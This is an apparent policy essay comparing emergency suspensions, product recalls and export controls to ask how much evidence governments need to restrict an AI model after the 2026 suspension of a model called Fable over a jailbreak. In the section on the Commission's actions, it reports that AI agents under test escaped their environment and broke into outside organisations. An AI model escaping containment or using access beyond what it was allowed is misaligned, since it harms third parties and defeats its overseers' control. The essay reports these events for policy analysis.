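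Barchi won because New York law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing after his suspension. The law set no date for the hearing and gave the racing board another 30 days to decide, so he would probably have served all 15 days of the suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Court held that the state had to offer a hearing that would begin and end "without appreciable delay".

Two years later, the Court considered a federal law on surface coal mining that required the government to stop work immediately if an inspection revealed a violation that put the public in imminent danger. The mining companies objected that the law was too vague, and a lower court agreed, partly because three orders that inspectors had issued against one company were later overturned. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association, Inc* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. The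 justices thought its criteria were specific enough, and they saw the overturned orders as a sign that the appeals process worked. That is a fair point, but winning its appeals did not undo the significant losses the company had already suffered.

The government had five days to answer a mining company's request for temporary relief from a stop order, under the text published by govinfo, the US government's document service. The lower court had wanted an answer within 24 hours, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored the five days because nobody had shown that a faster reply was practical or that the longer wait had harmed a particular company.

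The mining law's definition of imminent danger would also be useful for AI. It covers conditions that officials could reasonably expect to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine before the operator could correct them. Whether a danger is imminent therefore depends on how quickly harm could occur compared with how long the repair would take. If a provider can block a jailbreak in an afternoon and attackers would need a week to exploit it, the danger is not imminent. The repair to Fable took more than two weeks, which would have helped the government's case if it could also show that serious harm was likely in that time.

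The longest wait came in a banking case. In December 1986 a federal grand jury indicted James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC suspended him the next month. It scheduled a hearing for 19 days after he asked for one, but the law allowed up to 30 days for the hearing and another 60 for a decision. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court found even the full 90 days acceptable in most cases.

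The justices distinguished Mallen from Barchi mainly by the evidence. A grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause that Mallen had committed a crime of dishonesty, so the suspension was unlikely to be baseless. The indictment had also damaged his reputation before the FDIC acted. The Court added that a suspended banker benefits from a careful decision, because an agency that has to decide in a hurry may leave the suspension in place.

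In *Mallen* the Court also stated the general rule that the government may postpone a hearing if it has an important interest that demands prompt action and "substantial assurance" that its action is not baseless. How long it may wait to hold the hearing depends on the harm the delay causes, the government's reasons for it, and the chance that the first decision was wrong.

Independent evidence therefore gives the government more time. If a body such as CAISI had reproduced a serious danger before a restriction, its finding would serve much the same purpose as the grand jury's. An order based mainly on a report from the provider's competitor would need a much faster review. Fable was offline for less than three weeks, so a review on the FDIC's timetable could have ended long after the model came back. The provider could then complain, as Barchi did, that it had suffered the whole penalty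 before the government had to prove its case. The government could reply that courts give it more freedom on national security, and the export-control letter it used against Anthropic comes under separate rules.

### How the standard changed for painkiller suspensions

Companies and doctors who handle controlled drugs in the United States must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA can suspend a registration before any hearing if it finds an imminent danger to public health or safety. Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019) explains that these immediate suspension orders can stop a distributor from shipping pain pills. They were among the agency's strongest tools against companies that let opioids reach the black market.

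Until 2016 the law did not define "imminent danger". Congress then defined it as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that, without a suspension, someone would die, suffer serious bodily harm or abuse a controlled drug. The threat must also result from the registered company or person failing to meet their legal duties, such as preventing theft and illegal sales.

This definition is harder to meet for a distributor than for a clinic that sells prescriptions to anyone who pays. A distributor ships pills to pharmacies, which sell them to patients, some of whom resell them. Investigators may be sure that thousands of suspicious pills will eventually do harm but be unable to show that the next shipment poses an immediate threat. AI providers are in a similar position because their models harm victims only through other people's choices. A legislature that copied this wording for AI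 would make it difficult to restrict a model over a serious danger that was not yet immediate.

The number of orders fell sharply, but mostly before the new definition. The DEA issued 59 in the 2011 fiscal year and five in 2015, according to Fox Business' *DEA response to opioid crisis questioned in new Inspector General report*. It issued more in 2012 than from 2013 to 2017 combined, the Anchorage Daily News reports. The number rose slightly in the year after the law took effect, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet.

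Critics of the 2016 law believe that it crippled the DEA. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that Congress had passed it under heavy lobbying from the drug industry and that it made the orders almost impossible to use. Its supporters in Congress had said it would give companies clearer rules and protect patients' access to medicine. The number of orders fell before the law was passed, so the law can't have caused that fall, though it may have kept the number from recovering. The number rose slightly afterwards, but there were so few orders a year that the rise doesn't show the law was harmless.

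The Post had offered another explanation in 2016, which was that field offices wanted to use the power but the DEA's own lawyers were making it difficult. The Daily Caller News Foundation likewise describes officials having to provide more and more evidence before they could issue an order. If this account is right, the agency raised its standard of proof in practice while the law's wording stayed the same. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because nobody publishes the cases that an agency's lawyers turn down.

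The third explanation is that the DEA had fewer obvious targets. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) covers 2010 to 2017. According to Fox Business, it attributes part of the decline to the closure of many "pill mills", clinics that prescribed opioids with little medical reason. But opioid deaths rose sharply between 2013 and 2017, so the DEA still had dangers to address. The inspector general, Michael Horowitz, said there was too little data to judge the effect of the 2016 law, according to the Press Herald.

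In its defence, the DEA said it had taken away about 900 registrations a year for eight years. Those removals protected the public, but the total doesn't show how quickly the agency stopped the most dangerous suppliers. The lawyers' resistance and the clinic closures fit the timing better than the law, though the public figures can't separate their effects.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

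American aviation law gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a broader emergency power. The agency's head can issue an order without notice after concluding that a safety emergency requires immediate action. In March 2019, the FAA waited for more evidence than the law seems to require.

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. A Lion Air jet of the same model had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. China's aviation regulator grounded the model on 11 March. It noted that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off, and it invoked a policy of zero tolerance for safety hazards. It did not yet know why the Ethiopian pilots had lost control or whether the two crashes had the same cause.

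On 12 March the FAA said its review had found no systemic performance problems and no basis for grounding the aircraft. European regulators suspended flights the same day. The FAA followed on 13 March, after investigators found evidence in the wreckage of the crashed jet's configuration just after take-off, and improved satellite tracking showed that its flight path resembled the Lion Air jet's. The FAA's order described a possible shared cause that needed investigation, so even the regulator that waited longer acted well before anyone had proved the cause.

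Investigators later found that the same flight-control software had pushed down the nose of both aircraft after false sensor readings. China's early decision was therefore right, and its reasoning was sensible, because two similar crashes are extraordinary for a new airliner with only a few hundred in service. The FAA also had evidence beyond the Ethiopian crash, since its own analysts had estimated after the Lion Air accident that the unrepaired fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

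No MAX crashed during the two days between the Chinese and American orders, but that doesn't prove the FAA was right to wait, since the aircraft were still carrying passengers. Waiting did give the FAA physical and satellite evidence, and so a firmer reason to act. A regulator considering an AI model can often get comparable evidence in a day or two by having someone reproduce the reported behaviour. Unlike the FAA, though, it may be acting on a predicted harm, with no accident to examine.

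The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. Airlines in China did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. The Chinese regulator had grounded the plane first, on the thinnest evidence, and its restriction lasted longest, although trade tensions with the United States may have contributed to the delay.

### Precaution in the European courts

Under the precautionary principle in European Union law, authorities may protect people from a serious risk while scientists are still unsure whether it exists or how large it is. The EU's courts have had to decide how much evidence authorities need to invoke the principle.

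The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. In December 1998 EU governments withdrew its authorisation, fearing that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people and make related human medicines less effective. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the concern had first arisen.

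In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court upheld the ban. Authorities could act before the danger was fully proved, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk or mere conjecture. They needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and the available data had to adequately support their fears. They could reject their experts' conclusion only if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The evidence included research on how resistance spreads between bacteria and a new Danish experiment on rats.

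A misuse report could meet this test without showing that anyone has been harmed. A reproduced jailbreak that gives useful help with a biological weapon would be much more than conjecture, even if experts disagreed about how many people could follow the instructions. A restriction would be harder to defend if it rested only on the possibility that someone could extend a minor jailbreak into a dangerous one. Officials would need at least technical evidence that the model's safeguards were likely to fail in that way.

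*Fidenato* (2017) set a stricter limit for products that regulators have already approved. Italy prosecuted Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer, for growing a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised but Italy had banned in July 2013. Italy had sent the European Commission studies by Italian research institutes and asked for emergency measures. The EU's food safety agency examined the studies and found no new scientific evidence that justified such measures.

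The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country could use the emergency power in the law on genetically modified food only if it was evident that a product was likely to pose a serious risk, so precaution alone was not enough. The court accepted this higher threshold because the maize in this case had already gone through a full scientific assessment before anyone could sell it. A country could still justify a ban with new and reliable evidence, but not by repeating old doubts.

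By the same reasoning, a government that has formally assessed and approved an AI model should need new evidence to withdraw it in an emergency. This argument would have helped Anthropic only a little in June 2026, because US and British testers had examined Fable's safeguards before launch but no authority had approved the model. The ruling also interprets one food law and does not govern the EU AI Act, which has its own conditions for restricting a model.

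### Emergency orders against AI services

Governments had blocked AI services at short notice before the Fable suspension. The table lists four orders, the evidence behind each, and the time until users regained access.

| Order | Main evidence | Return of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against ChatGPT, 30 March 2023 | A recent data leak, no age checks, and no clear legal basis for using personal data in training | 28 April 2023, after 29 days |
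| Italy against DeepSeek, 30 January 2025 | The company's answers to questions about its use of personal data | No similarly quick return |
| Indonesia against Grok, 10 January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people, made without their consent | 1 February 2026, after 22 days |
| Malaysia against Grok, 11 January 2026 | Similar images, and replies from the company that officials found inadequate | 23 January 2026, after 12 days |

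Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT ten days after a software fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI had disclosed the fault itself, so the authority had little need to test anything. The harder questions were legal, such as whether OpenAI could use Italians' personal data to train its models. The authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing that data, and the company blocked Italian users in response.

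On 11 April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI would have to make. The company gave users more information, let them object to the use of their data in training, and added an age check. The service returned before the end of the month. In December 2024, after a full investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome annulled that fine in March 2026, almost three years after the temporary block had ended.

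The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, where they stored it and how they used it for training. It gave them 20 days to answer, but they replied almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient and issued its order on 30 January.

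DeepSeek's refusal to accept the Garante's authority was a stronger reason to act than any technical finding the Garante had at that point, because it suggested that more questions would achieve little. OpenAI, by contrast, had been willing to negotiate a fix. The order covered only the companies' handling of Italians' data. People could still download DeepSeek's published weights and run the model on their own computers, but doing so sends no data to DeepSeek, so it did not defeat the order's purpose. No court appears to have ruled on the order.

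The two Grok blocks came closest to a response to misuse. Users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women and children to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. Many of the results were public, so officials could see the harm without a reporter, a jailbreak or a laboratory test. They also knew which product had made the images because Grok posted them from its own account.

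Malaysia's communications regulator sent the companies behind X and Grok two notices in the week or so before it blocked Grok. The regulator said their replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images and did not address the tool's design. The companies therefore had a chance to respond before the block, even though the regulator acted within days. Malaysia restored Grok after X added safeguards, and Indonesia restored it on condition that the company kept its written promises.

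Users could easily avoid the blocks with a virtual private network, which hides their location. The blocks' effect on Grok's design is also uncertain, because Britain, the European Union and California were pressuring the company at the same time. X restricted the editing of real people's photographs in mid-January, while both blocks were still in force. No court seems to have reviewed either block. They lasted 12 and 22 days, so a court would have had to work unusually fast to review them.

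## What triggers a product recall

Anthropic described the June 2026 order as a recall, but few product recalls begin with a government order. Regulators of household goods, cars and medical devices usually start by asking the maker for information. They investigate if the answers worry them, and they order a recall only if the maker won't agree to one. Each step puts more pressure on the company and generally requires more evidence. The European Union's powers over AI models follow a similar sequence.

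### Household products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household goods in the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations' *16 CFR Part 1115* (2019) requires makers, importers, distributors and retailers to notify the agency once they have information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaks a safety rule, contains a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company must report within 24 hours. If it isn't sure what the information means, it can usually take up to ten working days to investigate first.

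Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *16 CFR § 1115.11* (2014), a company can report a possible problem while denying that its own information supports the conclusion that there is one. Consumer Product Safety Commission staff then make a preliminary decision, using evidence from the company or anyone else. A similar rule would suit AI providers, who could tell a government about a jailbreak early without conceding that it was serious. Amazon's finding about Fable might not have triggered a duty to report, though, because it was much stronger evidence of a bypass than of a serious danger.

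To decide whether a hazard is substantial, CPSC staff consider the pattern of the defect, how many defective products people have bought, and how severe the risk is. Most cases end in a voluntary recall. If a company refuses, the CPSC must hold a formal hearing before ordering one, which can take years. In July 2021 it began a case against Amazon over goods that other businesses had sold through Amazon's site, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound. It didn't rule that Amazon was responsible for the goods until July 2024.

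When the CPSC can't wait that long, it can go to a federal court. It must argue that the product presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury, and a judge can then order temporary protection while the case continues. This gets the agency a faster decision, but it has to convince a judge who is independent of it, whereas the order against Fable didn't need approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

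Federal law also limits what the CPSC can publish about a named company. The agency must take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair, and it normally gives the company 15 days to comment first. It can shorten that period if it finds that public health and safety require it. In April 2021 it warned families with small children or pets to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after 39 incidents, including the death of a child. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading". Eighteen days later the company agreed to a recall, and its chief executive apologised for not acting sooner.

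A warning is less drastic than a recall and can reach people quickly. Parents who read about a dangerous treadmill keep their children away from it. Warning the public about an AI model would be riskier, because criminals who read about a jailbreak may look for it. A government could still warn likely victims privately, or announce that a problem exists without describing the technique.

### Road vehicles

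NHTSA, the road safety agency that rejected the Tesla petition, looks for patterns in drivers' complaints. If it finds one, it opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for the complaints, repair records and crash reports it holds. If the concern is more serious, staff carry out an engineering analysis, testing parts, inspecting vehicles and comparing them with similar models. Each stage can take months.

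NHTSA may then ask the manufacturer to recall the vehicles. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can publish an initial decision that a safety defect exists, hear the company's response and issue a final order. The company can challenge that order in court. Manufacturers usually recall their vehicles well before this point, so courts have rarely had to decide how much proof the law requires.

One court case, *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, concerned wheels on pickup trucks that General Motors (GM) built between 1960 and 1965. According to the trial court's opinion, regulators asked GM for information in 1968, after reports that the wheels were failing. GM admitted that the number of failures was "significant" but blamed the owners, some of whom had overloaded their trucks. The trial judge decided that a large number of failures amounted to a defect, whatever the cause.

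The appeals court took a narrower view in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, where Leventhal (1975) wrote that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation. Normal operation included abuse by owners that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but parts that had worn out with age didn't count. The government didn't need to identify the engineering fault. GM could still defend itself by showing that owners had abused the trucks in ways it could not have foreseen.

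The threshold for a "significant" number of failures is low. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that it meant only a "non-de minimis" number, or more than a trivial one, and not a substantial percentage of the vehicles. Once the government shows that the defect caused that many failures, the manufacturer must disprove a defect in the whole class. The government still lost that case, which concerned the brakes on GM's 1980 X-cars. Drivers had reported many skids, but cars skid for other reasons too, and the judge wasn't persuaded that the brakes had caused these.

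### The Toyota inquiry

In August 2009, an off-duty police officer and three members of his family died near San Diego when their borrowed Lexus, a Toyota brand, sped out of control. The wrong floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Complaints about other Toyotas then rose sharply. By May 2010, reports to NHTSA blamed sudden acceleration in Toyotas for 89 deaths over about ten years, and many people suspected a fault in the throttle electronics.

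By March 2010, Toyota had recalled millions of cars for two mechanical problems, floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal and pedals that could stick. Investigators could see how each problem made a car speed up, so NHTSA pressed for repairs without first settling whether faulty electronics could also cause it. NHTSA needed to answer that question before demanding that Toyota replace the throttle system, and that month it asked NASA's engineers to help.

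Over ten months the engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of software, tested the circuits, exposed cars to strong electromagnetic interference, and inspected vehicles whose owners had complained. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous high-speed incidents. They found that a particular pair of faults in the pedal sensors could partly open the throttle without setting off a warning, but they found little sign in repair records that this was happening on the road.

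NHTSA read the data recorders from crashed Toyotas and found that in most cases the driver had not braked, which suggested that many had pressed the wrong pedal. It also concluded that publicity was the main reason for the number and timing of the complaints. Drivers who might have blamed themselves for a strange incident in 2007 had a reason to report it in 2010, after seeing Toyota executives questioned by Congress.

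Reports about an AI model would probably follow the same pattern. After news of a jailbreak, users will search old conversations for suspicious answers, and security firms will look for customers who might be affected. An official who receives 200 reports in the following week should find out how many describe events from before the news broke, and how many describe the same prompt. The Toyota complaints were useful for choosing which cars to test, but counting them couldn't show whether the cause was a trapped pedal or driver error.

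NASA's engineers also said they couldn't prove that the electronics would never cause unintended acceleration, because the system was too complicated to test in every possible state. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota responsible for a fatal 2007 crash after hearing from a software expert who had studied the code for longer than NASA and believed its flaws could cause a loss of throttle control. The jury was judging one crash under a civil standard of proof, so its verdict doesn't overturn NASA's findings about the complaints as a whole, but it does suggest that ten months of good testing may leave room for reasonable doubt.

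Toyota's statements about its own cars were also unreliable. In 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion and admitted that it had misled customers about the floor mats and sticking pedals. So although the public was probably wrong about the electronics, it was right that Toyota was hiding a danger.

### Medical devices and food

If the FDA finds a "reasonable probability" that a medical device would cause serious harm to health or death, it must order the company, before any hearing, to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The FDA can require a recall only after the company has had a chance to respond at an informal hearing, held within ten days of the order. For a hosted AI model, the stop order and the recall would be nearly the same step, because customers have nothing to return once the provider cuts off access, so an early hearing would matter even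 more.

Congress has lowered the amount of proof the FDA needs to detain food, which means ordering a company to keep it where it is. A 2002 law required "credible evidence or information" that the food threatened serious harm or death. Since 2011 the FDA has needed only "reason to believe" that the food is adulterated or misbranded, for example because it contains bacteria or its label omits an ingredient.

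The second phrase sounds weaker, but the change in what officials must show probably matters more. They used to need evidence of a threat to health or life. Now they can detain food over a violation that may hurt nobody. A detention normally lasts up to 20 days, or 30 if the FDA needs longer to begin a court case. A mistaken detention therefore costs the company less than a recall would, although perishable food may be worthless by the end.

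The same 2011 law requires stronger evidence for a compulsory food recall than for a short hold. The FDA needs a "reasonable probability" both that the food breaks the rules and that it will cause serious harm or death, and it must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. It issued its first compulsory recall order in April 2018, after tests found salmonella in a company's kratom, a plant-based supplement, and the company ignored a request to recall it. A law on AI models could similarly let officials restrict one function for a few days on a reasonable suspicion, but require a tested finding of serious danger before they withdraw the model.

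### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to take comparable steps against providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The strongest powers cover systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay doesn't directly affect the enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

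The table lists the main steps, with wording from the Act as adopted in 2024 and the procedural rules of July 2026.

| Step | What the law requires | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts send an alert | "Reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | None |
| The Commission requests information | The information is "necessary" for assessing compliance | More than 30 providers in August, OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
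| The Commission evaluates the model | Information from the provider is "insufficient", or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | None announced |
| The Commission requests safety measures | The evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | None |
| The Commission requests that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None |
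| The Commission orders urgent interim measures | A "prima facie finding of an infringement" and an urgent risk of serious damage | None |

The experts sit on a 60-member scientific panel, whose appointment the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of them to support an alert. The alert must also give reasons and describe the relevant facts, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, but getting 31 experts to agree that the evidence meets it could take days. Members may not work for AI providers or have contracts with them that could affect their independence, so an alert would be a good answer to doubts about a reporter's motives. The panel held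 a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

The Commission can act without an alert. It starts with an informal discussion with the provider about compliance and may use stronger powers if that isn't enough, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It doesn't need to suspect danger to make a formal information request, but under *Article 91* it has to state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and the deadline. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a provider risks a fine if it gives a false or incomplete answer or refuses access to its model.

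When the European Commission evaluates a model, it can demand much more access than an ordinary user has. Its testers may get the same access as the provider's own employees, including to the model's weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) also lets it require the provider to switch off logging that would record the tests, so that the provider can't watch what the testers try and quietly adjust its safeguards to match. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, and it may need to do so often, since its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

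### How much proof an EU withdrawal would need

Under Article 93, the Commission can request safety measures only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the only stated condition for withdrawing a model is that it be "necessary and appropriate". This wording is odd because, read literally, the Commission could remove a model from the market on less evidence than it would need to request a safety measure such as a better filter.

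A court probably wouldn't accept that reading. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would have to explain why a lighter step wasn't enough. In *Pfizer* the court also required adequate scientific support before authorities could act on an uncertain risk. The Commission would be wise to evaluate a model before asking a provider to withdraw it, even though the article doesn't require this.

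Interim measures are the EU's closest equivalent to the order against Fable. The Commission may urgently prevent a provider from offering a model if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or the public interest, and it can do so before opening a case that could lead to a fine. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that would establish a breach if nobody rebutted it, and such evidence could be available within days.

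But the Commission must find that the provider broke the Act, and a successful jailbreak doesn't establish that. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company can do this carefully and still miss a jailbreak technique. In the Fable case, the Commission would have needed some evidence that Anthropic's testing or safeguards fell short of the Act's standards. The jailbreak might have been part of that evidence, but the thousands of hours of testing before launch would have counted in Anthropic's favor.

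A provider could also challenge the legality of the interim power itself, which no court has had to decide. The Commission created the power in a regulation whose stated purpose is to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. The provider might argue that such a regulation can't add a power to ban a model. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict models and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency.

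Providers normally have a right to reply before the Commission acts. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, borrows the safeguards of an earlier EU law on product inspections, which gives companies at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the company is heard afterwards. In proceedings over a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but it can't see the Commission's file until it receives those findings. A company facing an interim ban might therefore have to defend itself without the full evidence, as Anthropic complained it had to do in June.

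### What the Commission has done so far

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. On 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

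Those incidents involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. During tests in the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic agent gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

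*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So four months after gaining the power to recall a model, it was still at an early stage of enforcement. Legal doubt may be part of the reason, since the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. A jailbreak of a public model would not raise that doubt.

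### Where the comparison with defects fails

The agents' break-ins resembled ordinary product defects because no malicious customer had asked for them, just as a faulty brake injures people who drive normally. Most misuse reports differ because a jailbroken model hurts someone only when a criminal decides to use it, so a provider can argue that the criminal, not the product, is the cause.

Product law only partly supports that argument. Leventhal counted foreseeable abuse by owners as normal operation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*16 CFR Ch. II*, 2005), the CPSC considers "reasonably foreseeable use or misuse" when it judges how likely an injury is. Providers foresee jailbreaks, since they employ people to look for them. But these rules mostly concern careless owners and curious children, and regulators have been less willing to blame a product for a deliberate crime.

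In 2022, videos on TikTok showed thieves how to start certain Hyundai and Kia cars without a key. The cars lacked an immobiliser, a common anti-theft device. By February 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. That April the attorneys general of 17 states and Washington, DC, asked NHTSA to order a recall. The agency declined, saying its safety standard didn't cover criminals who break open a steering column. The companies offered owners a free software update instead.

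Fiat Chrysler took the opposite course in July 2015. Two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had taken control of a moving Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it. Three days after the journalist's story appeared, the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles, although it knew of no real attack. The Jeep's flaw let an attacker endanger the people inside directly, while a stolen Kia became dangerous because of how the thief drove it. Most AI misuse looks more like the Kia thefts, since a criminal has to act on the model's answer, but an AI agent that can carry out an attack by itself is closer to the Jeep.

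The Jeep recall also shows why failure rates are a poor guide to risk when someone is looking for the flaw. No Jeep had failed this way in ordinary use, so a regulator counting failures would have found none. Suppose 10 million people use an AI model and one in a million finds a particular jailbreak by accident. That is only ten people, but if one of them publishes the prompt and it works nine times out of ten, anyone who wants the forbidden answer can get it the same day.

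Counting can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Jailbreaks are so common that under the GM test almost every provider would have to prove that its model wasn't defective. A regulator that borrowed this test would have to count only bypasses that produced a serious capability gain. Counts are still useful for measuring spread. If a provider finds three accounts in its logs using a technique on Monday and 400 on Thursday, the danger has become much more urgent.

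The provider of a hosted model can sometimes repair it within days, whereas Fiat Chrysler had to post USB sticks to owners, and some recalled cars never get repaired. A regulator therefore has less reason to withdraw a model if a reliable repair is close. However, a quick patch may only shift the misuse to another technique, because attackers will look for a way round it, which isn't a risk with a physical defect such as a floor mat that traps a pedal. The regulator should have someone test variations of the original technique before accepting the repair.

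Owners of a recalled car usually keep driving it until a garage can fit the new part, sometimes with a temporary precaution such as removing the floor mat. The equivalent for an AI model is to block the affected function and keep the rest running while the provider works on a repair. In June 2026 that might have meant blocking requests to fix code, which would have hurt programmers but left Fable available for everything else.

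## What export-control practice requires

An export control can start with a ban, unlike a product recall, which usually starts with questions to the maker. American export law covers goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to make or use a controlled item. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers the law, can require a licence for a transaction that needed none the day before. The company must then halt the transaction until it has a licence, and people who wilfully disobey face up to 20 years in prison.

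### Why export control moves fast and explains little

Officials who block an export are predicting what the buyer, or whoever gets the item from the buyer, might do with it. No laboratory test can settle that, and by the time anyone sees the misuse, the item is already abroad. This is a good reason to act on weaker evidence than a recall would need. That reason applies less well to a hosted AI model, because the provider can cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous, though it can't take back what that user has already learned.

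Much of the evidence is also secret. An intercepted message might show that a trading firm in one country buys for an army in another, and publishing it would reveal to the firm how US officials found out. Officials therefore often announce a conclusion without explaining it, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision rests on strong secret evidence or on none.

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and give reasons, and it allows a court to set aside a decision that it finds arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from these requirements. A practical argument for the exemption is that foreign buyers who read about a proposed ban would stock up before it took effect.

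A company can still argue in court that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but the second argument succeeds only if BIS clearly exceeded them. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made the second argument after BIS restricted exports to it in 2020 over alleged forced labour, saying that Congress had not authorised such restrictions for human rights reasons. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to block the restriction because the law did not clearly forbid it, so the court did not need to decide whether the allegation was true.

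### Four tools and their tests

BIS has several ways to stop an export quickly. The table compares four of them.

| Tool | What officials must find | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, a public list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American items | "Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party is or may become involved in activity against US interests | Until a committee of agencies removes the party |
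| Temporary denial order, which bars a party from exporting or receiving American items | The order is necessary to prevent an "imminent violation" of export rules | Up to 180 days, renewable |
| Is-informed letter under the military-intelligence rule | An "unacceptable risk" of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in listed countries | Until BIS withdraws it |
| Interim control on an emerging technology | The technology is "essential to the national security" | Until BIS replaces or withdraws it |

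The Entity List has the most demanding factual test. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a party by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one, so a mistaken listing is harder to undo than to make. BIS can't list an American company, so it could list a foreign group that used Claude for cyberattacks but not Anthropic.

A single BIS official can sign a temporary denial order without hearing the company. The order is meant to prevent an imminent violation, meaning one that is close in time or very likely. BIS can renew an order repeatedly, but officials must justify it again each time. BIS first issued an order against the Iranian airline Mahan Air in 2008 and kept renewing it for more than 15 years. This tool would have been a poor fit for Fable, because a jailbreak doesn't show that the provider is about to break an export rule.

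"Unacceptable risk" is a different kind of test because it sets no minimum probability. An official could put the chance that Chinese military intelligence will obtain a model at one in 50 and still call the risk unacceptable if the harm would be grave enough. In *Re B*, the British judges kept the gravity of the harm out of the standard of proof, but here it is part of the test. A company that gets a letter without reasons therefore can't tell whether officials thought the harm was likely, or unlikely but very grave.

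Congress created interim controls for technologies too new to appear on any control list. Officials from several agencies are supposed to identify such a technology first, after inviting public comment. They must consider how far other countries have developed it and whether a control would keep it from spreading. This resembles how testers measure a model's capability gain by comparing it with other models. Once officials identify a technology, BIS can control it immediately, even by sending a letter to one company.

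### Letters about AI chips

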